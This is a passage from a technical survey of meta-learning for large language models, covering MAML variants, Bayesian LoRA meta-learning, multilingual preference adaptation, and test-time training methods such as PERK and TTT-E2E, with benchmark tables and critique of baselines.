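The scores over all test datasets (4 to 26 per split) are more reliable. On these, the channel versions beat channel MetaICL in five of the seven splits, by 0.7 to 4.4 points, and trailed by less than half a point in the other two. With a tenth of the training data, the one-task channel version led in six splits, with an average lead of 0.7 points across all seven. A small gain for channel models therefore seems real, although training took more than twice as long.

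With direct models, the four-task version did not improve on MetaICL, averaging 41.0 over all test datasets against MetaICL's 41.2. The one-task version sometimes did much worse than GPT-2 without this training. After training on other tasks, it scored 20.4 on question answering and 16.4 on paraphrase, compared with GPT-2's 39.0 and 37.3. Sinha and colleagues list unstable training, sensitivity to the learning rate and occasional catastrophic forgetting (losing abilities the model had before) among the method's limitations.

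### Testing adaptation directly

MAML is supposed to make a model quick to fine-tune, and a second experiment tested this. Sinha and colleagues gave each trained model 16 examples of the new task, took one gradient step per example, and then tested it with a prompt as before. Again taking the better of the two versions, they count five wins out of seven over MetaICL for direct models and the same for channel models.

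Most of those leads existed before the fine-tuning. The 16 steps raised direct MetaICL's score by an average of 1.2 points over the seven splits, and raised the scores of the two MAML-en-LLM versions by between 1.1 and 1.2 points each. All three channel models changed by an average of at most about a third of a point in either direction. Meta-training therefore produced no visible advantage in learning from gradient steps.

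The steps may have been too small to reveal an effect. The learning rate was $10^{-7}$, a hundredth of the training rate, so sixteen Adam steps could move a typical weight by only about $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$. A fairer test would tune the step size for each model.

### A distribution over LoRA weights

Storing an adapted copy of the model for each task is one of MAML's main burdens at this scale. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models* avoids it with Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning for LoRA (ABMLL). Zhang and colleagues treat the weights as uncertain. Global weights $\theta$ describe what tasks have in common, and each task $i$ has its own weights $\phi_i$, assumed to be drawn from a normal distribution centred on $\theta$. Learning a task means finding $\phi_i$ that fit its examples without straying too far from $\theta$.

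Storing these distributions for full weight matrices would at least double the size of the model, so ABMLL uses LoRA to produce their means and variances. Each adapted matrix has four low-rank corrections, which give the mean and variance of the global weights and of the current task's weights. After each task, ABMLL resets the task's corrections to the global ones and reuses them for the next task, so memory doesn't grow with the number of tasks. In the experiments, its peak memory was 7.6% above that of ordinary LoRA. By contrast, the number of parameters in LiFT, another Bayesian method for LoRA, increases linearly with the number of tasks. DeGAML-LLM, presented at ACL 2026, also separates general parameters from task-specific ones.

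The training objective adds up, over tasks,

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(D_i \mid \phi_i)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi_i)\,\|\,p(\phi_i \mid \theta)\big),$$

where $D_i$ is the task's data, $q(\phi_i)$ is the distribution the method has learned for the task's weights, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. A further KL term keeps the global weights close to a fixed prior. The first part is the usual loss, and the second charges the task for moving away from the global weights.

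For one weight, if both distributions have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the KL term is $(\mu_\phi - \mu_\theta)^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\mu_\phi$ and $\mu_\theta$ are the task mean and the global mean. The inner loop takes five steps on the task's weights, and this term pulls them back toward the global mean. The outer loop then takes one step on the global weights. The same term now pulls the global mean toward the task's, by an amount proportional to

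$$\frac{\beta}{\sigma^2}\,(\mu_\phi - \mu_\theta).$$

Like Reptile, ABMLL moves the starting point part of the way to where the inner loop ended, though the match is only approximate because ABMLL trains through the LoRA factors. ABMLL also uses random noise on the weights and learns the variances, which lets some weights move more freely than others. Neither method differentiates through the inner steps.

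The factor $\beta$ is essential because the KL terms sum over every entry of the adapted weight matrices, more than a billion in Llama 3 8B, while the loss covers only the answers to a batch of two questions. Validation accuracy was 64.5% at $\beta = 1$, where the KL terms have their full weight. It rose to 75.2% at $\beta = 10^{-8}$ and fell to 60.6% at $\beta = 10^{-16}$, where the global weights and the tasks are practically no longer linked.

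### How much ABMLL adds to Reptile

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen2 models, with 8 and 7 billion weights, on multiple-choice versions of much the same collection of tasks as MetaICL. Every model then took five gradient steps on small batches from each test dataset before answering the rest. The baselines differ only in how they trained:

- Ordinary LoRA trained on all the tasks shuffled together.
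- Task-by-task LoRA took five steps on one task, then five on the next, without ever going back to a shared starting point.
- Reptile did the same but moved its starting point only halfway toward the result after each task.

Task-by-task LoRA is Reptile with the starting point moved all the way to the weights trained on each task, so the last two baselines differ only in how far the starting point moves. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with Llama 3 before the slash and Qwen2 after it. The first two columns give results on the same 15 classification datasets after training on other classification datasets or on a mixture of task types. The last three give results on a type of task left out of training.

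| Method | Classification, from classification | Classification, from a mixture | NLI | Paraphrase | Multiple-choice QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 71.6 / 66.3 | 71.4 / 66.0 | 78.5 / 79.7 | 59.9 / 63.3 | 76.1 / 77.5 |
| Task-by-task LoRA | 74.5 / 69.6 | 71.4 / 67.4 | 75.5 / 79.1 | 55.1 / 62.2 | 76.0 / 77.8 |
| Reptile | 73.0 / 72.9 | 72.7 / 70.0 | 83.3 / 82.6 | 61.8 / 63.4 | 77.7 / 79.0 |
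| ABMLL | 75.2 / 74.1 | 73.3 / 72.4 | 82.2 / 83.6 | 61.6 / 66.1 | 77.4 / 77.2 |

ABMLL did best in the first column for both models, but on Llama 3, ordering the data by task accounts for 2.9 points of its 3.6-point lead over ordinary LoRA, and ABMLL adds only 0.7. The ordering stops helping when the test tasks are of a new type. Task-by-task LoRA did up to five points worse than ordinary LoRA on paraphrase and NLI, while Reptile and ABMLL mostly did better. Always returning to a shared starting point seems to keep the model from drifting toward the tasks it was trained on last.

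On Llama 3, ABMLL ties with Reptile on the three new types of task, though it scores slightly lower on each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two methods perform similarly here because the relevant skill is harder to learn from training tasks so different from the test. On Qwen2, ABMLL leads on NLI and paraphrase but trails by 1.8 points on multiple-choice questions, where it also scores slightly below ordinary LoRA. Reptile is much simpler than ABMLL, and ABMLL's average lead over it across all ten cells is under a point.

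Some of the "unseen" datasets in the first column are closely related to the training data. Six of the 15 test datasets come from TweetEval and ETHOS, collections of annotated social-media posts that also supplied training datasets. For example, the model trains on detecting a tweet's stance on Hillary Clinton and on abortion, then is tested on tweets about feminism and atheism. The NLI test includes SICK, which is also a training dataset, and the MetaICL splits have the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues also chose when to stop training and the value of $\beta$ by accuracy on the datasets they used for testing. This favours methods with more settings to tune, and ABMLL has the most.

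ABMLL's other advantage is better calibration, meaning the model's confidence more closely matches how often it's right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On the first column's test, Llama 3 had an error of 0.278 with Reptile, 0.318 with ordinary LoRA and 0.262 with ABMLL, which is still a gap of 26 percentage points and far from good calibration.

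The methods differ more clearly in robustness. Zhang and colleagues set a share of the neurons in each layer to zero. With 30% zeroed, Llama 3's accuracy on NLI was 79.0% after ABMLL, 74.3% after Reptile and 60.9% after ordinary LoRA. Zeroing just 1% lowered accuracy after ordinary LoRA by nine points. ABMLL adds random noise to the weights during training, which probably makes the model less dependent on their exact values. On multiple-choice questions, however, Reptile was just as robust as ABMLL.

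### Combining both kinds of adaptation

Gradient updates can be combined with in-context learning by putting worked examples in the prompts used in the inner and outer loops. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 this way with Reptile and ABMLL, and compared the results with MetaICL, which uses examples but has no inner loop. In the first classification test, MetaICL scored 71.0%, Reptile 74.2% and ABMLL 77.4%. On paraphrase, the scores were 61.6%, 64.0% and 68.1%, respectively. All three scored about 80% on multiple-choice questions.

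The combined method also beat ABMLL without examples, by 2.2 points on classification and 6.5 on paraphrase. The two kinds of adaptation therefore seem to provide partly different information, at least for these models.

In a harder test, models trained on the same 34 general classification datasets answered questions about law and chemistry from LegalBench and ChemBench. Qwen2 scored 53.4% on chemistry with MetaICL, 58.1% with Reptile and examples, and 58.4% with ABMLL and examples. On law, the same methods scored 75.7%, 78.8% and 78.3%. With Llama 3, the gains on law were similar, but all three methods were within a point of one another on chemistry. The inner loop therefore usually helped in new domains, and Reptile and ABMLL performed almost equally well there.

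### Treating each language as a task

Classification datasets are convenient for testing, but learning to answer well in a language for which little feedback exists is a more practical problem than learning a new classifier in five gradient steps. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son et al., 2026) treats each language as a task and uses first-order MAML to find a starting point that adapts to a new language.

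The training data are preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_\ell$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model $r$ first learns to score answers by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_\ell)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For example, if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives a probability of 0.88 to the correct preference, and the loss is 0.13. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the same loss, but replaces $r(x,y)$ with a multiple of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi$ is the language model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy. The model learns to make preferred answers more likely than the frozen copy does.

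The method applies MAML to the model that learns from the preference pairs, which is the reward model in RLHF and the language model itself in DPO. The inner loop takes one or two gradient steps on pairs from one language. The outer loop computes the loss on new pairs from the same language and uses its gradient to update the starting weights. Unlike MAML-en-LLM, the method always draws support and query examples from the same task, and in most runs its inner step size is three or five times the outer one.

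Lin and colleagues compare the meta-trained model with a well-chosen control, a multi-task model trained on the same multilingual data with the same code but with the inner step size set to zero. The control then adapts to the new language just as the meta-trained model does. A second baseline trains only on the new language's data.

Under their theory, which covers only simple models with linear scores, MAML should beat the control when its correction moves the starting point from the multi-task solution toward the midpoint of the individual tasks' solutions, as in the earlier one-weight example. When the correction points the other way, the theory doesn't guarantee an advantage. MAML's advantage over training on the new language alone doesn't depend on the correction's direction, as long as the inner step is small enough.

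### Results with 100 preference pairs

The experiments used Gemma 3 with 270 million weights and BLOOM with 7.1 billion, with LoRA for BLOOM only. For each target language, the model trained on four other languages, all Romance in the main tests, and then adapted to 100 pairs in the target language. The win rate is the share of 1,000 prompts on which a separate reward model scores the adapted model's answer higher than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows the results for DPO.

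| Model and target language | MAML | Multi-task | Target language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270M, French | 66.9 | 66.3 | 53.8 |
| 270M, Catalan | 70.6 | 69.8 | 63.5 |
| 270M, Romanian | 79.8 | 59.5 | 51.6 |
| 270M, Arabic | 75.4 | 61.1 | 53.7 |
| 270M, Slovak | 79.7 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| 270M, Indonesian | 76.9 | 63.6 | 49.0 |
| 270M, Malayalam | 65.0 | 57.3 | 54.0 |
| 270M, Kannada | 78.4 | 57.4 | 59.3 |
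| 7.1B, French | 59.9 | 58.5 | 52.1 |
| 7.1B, Catalan | 55.9 | 53.6 | 50.4 |
| 7.1B, Romanian | 62.8 | 58.2 | 57.3 |

MAML performs best in every row. For the small model, it beats multi-task training by less than a point in French and Catalan, which are close to the training languages, and by 8 to 21 points in the five languages from other families. The exception is Romanian, a Romance language in which MAML leads by 20 points. For the larger model, the lead is only 1.4 to 4.6 points.

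The study's largest reported gain, 33.4 points, came from the small model in Indonesian with RLHF, where MAML scored 82.1% and training on Indonesian alone scored 48.7%. The multi-task control scored 44.2%. In Slovak, the same pipeline gave 77.3% for MAML, 75.6% for multi-task training and 76.2% for Slovak alone, so little can be inferred about other languages from the largest gain.

A weak baseline also inflates the small model's scores. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the original Gemma model responds in English to a Romanian prompt about marketing, mostly with questions of its own. The MAML version responds mostly in Romanian, with garbled phrases and repetition. A model can beat this baseline largely by learning to respond in the right language. The larger model started from multilingual pretraining, so it had less to gain this way.

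The scores also depend on the judge, a reward model trained on the same preference datasets. On outside tests in French with 100 pairs, the small MAML model did slightly better than the others, scoring 28.9% on a multiple-choice knowledge test against 26.5% for the multi-task model. The larger models were indistinguishable from one another and from the untrained model. The main dataset for all the languages derives from one English collection of instructions, so a model tested on a new language may already have been trained on much the same requests in other languages.

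### What happens with more data

A good starting point should matter less as data for the new language grows, and for the larger model, MAML's advantage over multi-task training disappeared. With 8,000 pairs, MAML had the highest win rate in French, Catalan and Romanian, but with 40,000, multi-task training led in all three by 2 to 3 points. Lin and colleagues expected the gap to narrow somewhat because meta-training used fewer than 20,000 samples. For the small model with 40,000 pairs, MAML still led by 4 to 10 points in DPO. In RLHF, it led in Catalan and Romanian but trailed in French.

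The choice of training languages made little difference for the larger model. With French as the target and 100 pairs, Lin and colleagues compared a Romance group with two groups of distant languages, one of which was Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi. The three groups gave win rates within the margin of error of one another. This suggests that the meta-trained model learns how to answer well in general more than anything specific to a language family. Cutting the Romance group from four languages to two made the result only slightly worse.

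Meta-training added little time or memory. On one GPU, meta-training the 7.1-billion-parameter model with DPO took 23 hours, the same as the multi-task control, and peak memory was 137 GB, compared with 129 GB for the control. Meta-training the reward model took 10 hours instead of 8. Adapting to a new language with 100 pairs then took half an hour with DPO and a quarter of an hour for the reward model.

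## Training weights to absorb a document

In the preference experiments, the model adapted to labeled examples. Documents such as manuals, novels and court rulings have no labels, so the obvious way to train on one is to have the model predict each next token, as in pretraining. The document then becomes the support set, and the query is either a question about the document or the text that follows it.

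Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model the content of a document. A gradient step on a passage makes its wording more likely, which may not help the model answer a question worded differently. For example, models fine-tuned on a sentence of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is", a failure called the reversal curse. They usually can when the sentence is in the prompt. Meta-training aims to find starting weights from which a gradient step on a passage's wording also teaches its content.

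### Imitating a prompt with one gradient step

In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang and colleagues use the prompted model as a teacher. Take the passage "Bob works at Best Buy" and the question "Does Bob work at an electronics store?" One round of meta-training goes as follows:

1. Give a frozen copy of the original model the passage and the question, and record its answer and its token probabilities.
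2. Take one gradient step on the passage alone to lower the model's next-token loss.
3. Give the updated model the question without the passage, and measure how far its probabilities are from the recorded ones.
4. Differentiate that distance with respect to the starting weights, and move them to reduce it.

For a passage $c$ and a question $q$, the objective is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta_B}(\cdot \mid c, q)\,\|\,P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid q)\big) + \lambda L_{\text{LM}}(\theta), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \eta \nabla L(c;\theta),$$

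where $\theta_B$ are the frozen weights. The last term is an ordinary language-modelling loss, which protects the model's general abilities. Nobody has to write answers for this training. Zhang and colleagues also ran the usual MAML objective with correct answers as targets, and the two versions scored almost the same.

The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.2 1B with correct answers as targets. SQuAD consists of questions about short passages, and the WikiText task is to continue a text after learning from its earlier part.

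| What the model gets | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 35.2 | 33.1 |
| Passage in the prompt | 87.7 | 43.0 |
| One step, no meta-training | 47.3 | 29.1 |
| One step, all weights meta-trained | 58.6 | 37.2 |
| One step on an ordinary LoRA correction | 45.1 | 32.2 |
| One step on a meta-trained LoRA correction | 72.0 | 38.3 |

On SQuAD, meta-training all the weights closed a little over a quarter of the gap between plain fine-tuning and prompting, and meta-training a LoRA correction closed about three fifths. On WikiText, the gradient step without meta-training made the model worse than it was with no passage, so half of the 8-point gain from meta-training all the weights only repairs that damage.

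Zhang and colleagues suspect that LoRA did better on SQuAD because it limits overfitting. With about 82,000 training questions, the model began to overfit substantially after one pass through the data. On training questions, 34.7% of the answers were right only after the step, compared with 12.8% on new questions. Even with this small model, a batch of 16 nearly filled an 80 GB GPU.

The model does use the passage, and a step on the wrong text harms its accuracy. When the researchers took the step on a random passage from the same dataset, SQuAD accuracy fell to 29.7%, below the score with no passage, and WikiText accuracy fell almost to zero.

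Storing several passages at once worked poorly. The model that had trained on one passage at a time dropped from 57.2% to 39.6% when it had to absorb 16 together, while the base model scored 42.6%. Training on groups of 16 raised the score to only 46.6%. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) avoids the problem by storing a separate gradient for each document in a collection and using ordinary text search to choose which ones to fetch for a question. It meta-learns a starting point and step sizes so that one label-free gradient per document helps with later questions.

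Transfer between datasets was weaker still. After meta-training on WikiText and ordinary fine-tuning on SQuAD, the model scored 47.8% on SQuAD with one step, compared with 47.3% with no meta-training. Combining the two kinds of training gave 48.0%. The "unseen" passages behind the 58.6% and 72.0% results were therefore new to the model but came from a dataset it had trained on, and it seems to have learned to absorb SQuAD passages in particular.

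### Storing a long document in an adapter

In *PERK*, Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to documents of 8,000 tokens and more, with a LoRA adapter as the model's memory. For each training document, the procedure is:

1. Cut the document into segments of about 256 tokens, with a number on each if their order matters.
2. Compute the next-token loss on all the segments as one batch. A small extra network sets how much each token counts.
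3. Take four Adam steps on the adapter, with a separate learned step size for each layer and each step.
4. Remove the document, ask a question about it, and compute the loss on the answer.
5. Pass the gradient back through only the last one or two inner steps, and update the starting adapter, the step sizes and the small network.

For a new document, the first three steps produce an adapter that the model can use to answer any number of questions. The token weights in step 2 probably matter a lot, since most of a long document is irrelevant to any given question. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) handles this more directly by having the model select the relevant spans and training only on those. The selection adds time on short contexts, but on long ones the method is faster than several other test-time training methods.

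Chen and colleagues tested how much each part of PERK contributes, using a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights and documents of 1,000 tokens. On questions that require combining three facts, the full method scored 89.1%. It scored 82.4% with two inner steps instead of four, and 84.7% with an adapter of rank 16 instead of 256. The same model, fine-tuned to answer with the document in its prompt, scored 48.6%.

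Truncating the meta-gradient so that it passed through only the last inner step lowered accuracy on the easiest questions only slightly, from 100% to 98.8%. The first-order approximation lowered it to 92.4%, so at least some second-derivative information seems to help. Truncation saved enough memory to train on 8,000 tokens, while an earlier method from some of the same researchers ran out of memory at 2,000.

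The main tests used three kinds of long document. BabiLong hides short facts, such as "John moved to the bedroom", in web text. HotpotQA questions need information from two documents among many distractors. Student Records is a made-up database whose hardest questions require a figure such as the average grade of all students. In the table, scores are percentages, and the Qwen2.5 models were trained on 8,000-token documents. The first three columns are for 32,000-token documents, and the averages cover eight tasks.

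| Model | BabiLong, two facts | HotpotQA | Student Records, aggregate | Average, 8,000 tokens | Average, 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, document in prompt | 39.4 | 11.9 | 42.4 | 57.6 | 41.7 |
| 0.5B, PERK | 80.9 | 49.4 | 49.5 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| 7B, document in prompt | 42.7 | 39.8 | 45.8 | 66.3 | 54.5 |
| 7B, PERK | 84.4 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 78.2 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4.1, document in prompt | 80.6 | 65.8 | 49.4 | 75.1 | 69.0 |

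The fair comparison is between the two versions of each Qwen model, since both were trained on these tasks. At 32,000 tokens, PERK leads by 24 points with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one. PERK's near tie with GPT-4.1 means less because GPT-4.1 got only four worked examples. GPT-4.1 was also well ahead on HotpotQA, the most realistic of the three tests in the table.

PERK also handled long documents better. On documents of 128,000 tokens, 16 times the training length, the small model answered 61.4% of the one-fact questions correctly. The prompted version, which has a 32,000-token window, scored zero. With two techniques that extend the window without training, it scored 25.4%.

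Because the segments form a batch, a fact's position in the document has little effect on PERK's accuracy. In a test where the model had to find the right programming command among many, moving the relevant entry changed PERK's accuracy by one or two points. The prompted model's accuracy dropped close to zero when the entry was always in one place during training and somewhere else in testing. The prompted model beat PERK when the entry was always at the beginning, or always at the end, in both training and testing.

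All these tests use the kinds of question that the adapter trained on. The names and student numbers in the tests are new, but meta-training has taught the adapter to store grades or people's movements. Questions about the web text around the BabiLong facts would probably get much worse answers.

### Learning from failed attempts

The text in the inner loop need not be a document. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a LoRA adapter on eight attempts at one problem, written by several language models, and then have the adapted model solve the problem. The outer loop trains on 12,810 maths problems paired with such attempts, and uses solutions by stronger models as targets.

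In the hardest test, all eight attempts had wrong answers. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the adapted Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights scored 69.5%, while the best method that put the attempts in the prompt scored 32.9%. But the same model scored 71.7% when given no attempts and 16,000 tokens to think. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the models that learned from wrong attempts scored nearly five points lower than with thinking alone. When a minority of the attempts were right, the adapted models beat thinking alone by 7 to 10 points.

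The adapted model's lead over other ways of combining attempts doesn't come from extra compute. When only a minority of attempts were right, majority voting scored 22.6% with 1.5 times the compute, while the adapted model scored 35.4%. Training a separate adapter on each of eight attempts and voting on their answers scored 10.3 points lower than training one shared adapter, so the model gains something from learning the attempts together.

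The trained in-context control is weaker than it should be. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the same problems, attempts and solutions, with the attempts in its prompt. It scored 16.7% on the 2025 AIME when all the attempts in the prompt were wrong. The untrained model scored twice that with the same kind of prompt when allowed to think at length.

The method transferred to other subjects better than the SQuAD results would suggest. After training only on mathematics, the adapted models averaged 14 points above the strongest baseline on two sets of science questions. On one of them, GPQA, the larger model scored 22.5% after learning from eight wrong attempts and 51.5% when it reasoned without them, so the wrong attempts may have pulled it toward wrong answers. Replacing the target solutions with reinforcement learning in the outer loop raised the smaller model's score on GPQA from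 22.7% to 40.0%.

### Updating the weights while reading

PERK takes in a whole document before it answers anything. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon and colleagues instead update the model as it reads, and the goal is simply to predict the text that comes next. Their method, TTT-E2E, reads in chunks of $b$ tokens. If $W_{i-1}$ are the weights before chunk $i$ and $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$, the update after the chunk is

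$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t \in \text{chunk } i}\nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1}),$$

and the outer loop chooses the starting weights $W_0$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(W_0) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{t \in \text{chunk } i}\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

for a text of $T$ tokens. Each chunk is a query for the weights that earlier chunks have shaped, and then becomes support for the chunks after it.

Taking gradient steps while reading is an old technique called dynamic evaluation. It starts from weights trained to minimise $\ell_t(W_0)$, the loss of a model that never updates. TTT-E2E instead trains the starting weights to minimise the loss once the updates begin. Tandon and colleagues compare the two methods on a tiny transformer with no attention layers, which can use only the current token to predict the next. On texts of 128 tokens, dynamic evaluation barely improved the model. With meta-trained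 starting weights, the model did almost as well as a similar network with full attention.

That version updates after every token, which is slow, and a single odd token can make the gradients explode. The full-size method therefore updates every 1,000 tokens. Between updates, the weights contain no information about the current chunk, so the model also uses sliding-window attention over the most recent 8,000 tokens.

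TTT-E2E updates only the MLP layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the transformer blocks. It doesn't update the attention layers because doing so made the outer loop unstable. Each updated block also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, so that the updates don't erase what the model learned in pretraining. The layers are narrower to keep the total number of weights the same.

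### Which parts of TTT-E2E matter

Tandon and colleagues tested these choices on a model with 760 million weights. On texts of 8,000 tokens, where the window covers the whole text, an ordinary transformer had a loss of 2.827 and TTT-E2E had 2.805. That difference of 0.022 means TTT-E2E gives the correct next token about 2% more probability on average. When the chunks were also 8,000 tokens long, so that no update happened before the text ended, TTT-E2E had a loss of 2.825. The architecture changes therefore contribute almost nothing without the updates.

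The choice of inner loss also affects performance. Earlier test-time training methods gave each layer its own target, and the best of these reached a loss of 2.818. Replacing the separate targets with a single next-token loss at the end of the network lowered the loss to 2.806. Updating fewer but larger layers then halved the time needed to process a text and left the loss about the same.

The number of updated layers mattered little on short texts but a lot on long ones. With one or three of its 24 layers updated, the model fell behind full attention as the text grew. With six it kept up, and updating 12 was no better.

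The main test used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens, first on web text in sequences of 8,000 tokens and then on books in sequences of up to 128,000. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention by the same margin at every length. Sliding-window attention alone did worst at 128,000 tokens. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size state, also fell behind full attention as texts got longer. TTT-E2E processed a 128,000-token text 2.7 times as fast as full attention, because its time per token doesn't grow with text length.

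Training is still slow on short texts, which is a significant drawback. The advantage in loss also shrank as models grew to about 760 million weights and training data to about 48 billion tokens. Beyond that it mostly levelled off, though it still shrank slightly with model size. Tandon and colleagues expect this remaining decline to disappear in larger models, but they tested nothing above 3 billion weights. They also used only base models, without instruction tuning, and their one test of long generated text measured quality by another language model's loss.

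### What the updates store

TTT-E2E predicts text well but can't look things up. In one test, models were asked for a pass-key hidden in a long text. The table shows the percentage of the time each 3-billion-weight model found it. The second column is the share of the text that fits in the 8,000-token window.

| Text length in tokens | Share in the window | Sliding window alone | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
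|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50 | 50 | 46 | 100 |
| 32,000 | 25 | 26 | 24 | 100 |
| 64,000 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 100 |
| 128,000 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 99 |

TTT-E2E found the key about as often as a randomly placed key would still be inside the window, so the weights apparently kept nothing usable about it. Tandon and colleagues attribute this to compression, which drops details that look irrelevant.

PERK shows that gradient updates can store such details, since it recalled single facts from 128,000 tokens more than half the time. It differs from TTT-E2E in several ways, the most important of which is probably the outer loss. PERK's outer loop penalises the adapter for forgetting a fact needed to answer a question, while TTT-E2E's only rewards better prediction of ordinary text, where remembering a random number almost never helps.

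Even the improvement in prediction may come less from memory than it seems. TTT-E2E already had lower loss than full attention in the first 1,000 tokens, before any update. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because the starting weights only have to predict the opening chunk well, whereas fixed weights must work for the whole text. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), which proposes a rival method that updates the attention cache, examines the same loss curves up to 8,000 tokens and finds no sign that the advantage grows with more context. It also calculates that TTT-E2E keeps about 52% more data in memory for each text at that length.

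An update could therefore help partly by switching the model from settings for the start of a text to settings for the middle, whatever the text contains. Running the updates on a different book would test this, as Zhang and colleagues did with irrelevant passages. Past 8,000 tokens, though, the updates must help, because the same window without them gave the worst loss of all the methods.

*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) measured how much dynamic evaluation helps current open models with no meta-training. It took one gradient step per 128 tokens on part of the MLP layers in the last quarter of the blocks, with a 2,000-token window. On books, this lowered the loss of three models with standard attention by 5 to 8%. The loss of Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights fell from 3.093 to 2.922, while giving the unchanged model a 32,000-token window only lowered it to 3.091.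 The unchanged model was an easy baseline to beat because it gained almost nothing from 16 times as much context, so the result shows less about attention in general than about how little these models use the extra context on books.

Two models that already combine attention with Gated DeltaNet layers gained less than 1%. Saka argues that these layers do much the same job as the gradient step, since they also update a compact memory as the model reads.

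On eight benchmarks that require finding information, truncating the context to fit the window lowered accuracy by 6 to 50 points, and the gradient steps recovered none of the loss. Saka concludes that the updates pick up a document's style and vocabulary. Training on individual facts by next-token prediction gave worse results. The models recalled 30% of the facts, compared with 80% when the facts were in the prompt, and lost 36 to 38 points on grade-school mathematics.

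A different target worked much better. Saka had the model judge new inputs with a conclusion in its prompt, then trained an adapter to give the same judgments without the conclusion. The adapted model's accuracy matched the prompted model's almost exactly, and its mathematics score didn't change. Zhang and colleagues use essentially the same target, a model's own prompted behaviour. Saka's method needs no outer loop, but the model must generate training judgments for each new conclusion, whereas a meta-trained model needs only the text and one step.

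### Adding updates to a pretrained model

*In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) starts from an ordinary pretrained transformer, as Tandon and colleagues had proposed for TTT-E2E. It adds weight updates during reading and continues training on about 35 billion tokens, 20 billion in sequences of 32,000 tokens and 15 billion in sequences of 128,000. Scores on RULER, which tests finding and combining information in long texts, rose at every length from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

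The method gives up the exact next-token gradient. Each updated layer learns towards a local target that a small extra network builds from nearby activations, so the updates for many tokens can run in parallel. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, keep the parallel form but choose a target closer to the model's own task. At each position $t$, an updated MLP layer has an internal activation $z_t$, and the next token produces an input $h_{t+1}$ to the same layer. The update to the layer's output weights is

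$$\Delta W = \sum_t (P h_{t+1})\, z_t^{\top},$$

where $P$ is a matrix learned during continued training. The sum pushes the layer's output toward the state that the next token will create. It needs only a forward pass, because both $z_t$ and $h_{t+1}$ are already there when the model has read the text.

For the actual prompt, Ouyang and colleagues fit the same targets more exactly by solving a regression over at most the last 8,192 tokens. They apply the result while the model answers, then restore the original weights. Average RULER scores for texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. On LongBench-v2, which asks questions about real long documents, two of the models gained 5.6 and 3.7 points.

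However, Ouyang and colleagues found that, with the same data, compute and updated layers, the earlier in-place method did no better than the released models on RULER. This conflicts with the gains reported for that method, possibly because the models, text lengths or training data differed.

*GradLev* (2026) tries to keep token-by-token updates but compute them in parallel by predicting the backward signals each update needs. So far it has been tested on only one language model, which has 300 million weights and adapts only its final MLP layer.

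Ouyang and colleagues' updates supplement attention. The model still keeps the keys and values of the whole prompt while it answers, so it can look up facts through attention, but it doesn't get the memory savings that TTT-E2E was designed to provide.

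## How the variety of training tasks shapes what is learned

A model can infer a rule from the examples in its prompt, or it can use them to recognise one of its training tasks and apply what it already knows about that task. Both ways give good scores on familiar tasks, but recognition fails when the task is new. Researchers can rarely tell which is happening with natural language, because nobody can list every task in a language model's training data. They can tell when they invent the tasks and control which ones the model trains on.

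### Two estimators for one regression problem

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies the effect of task variety using linear regression. Each task is a hidden vector $w$ of $D$ numbers. Each example pairs a random input $x$ with the output $y = w^\top x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A transformer reads up to 16 such pairs and predicts each output from its input and the pairs before it. In the main experiments, $D$ was 8 and $\sigma^2$ was 0.25.

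Before training, the researchers drew $M$ task vectors from a normal distribution. The model trained only on these $M$ tasks, with fresh inputs and noise in every sequence. They then tested it on the same tasks and on new ones drawn from the same distribution.

This setting is useful because we can write down the best possible predictor for each test. Suppose a statistician is certain that the $M$ training tasks, $w^{(1)}, \ldots, w^{(M)}$, are the only ones that exist. After $k$ examples, the statistician's best estimate of $w$ averages the training vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples well:

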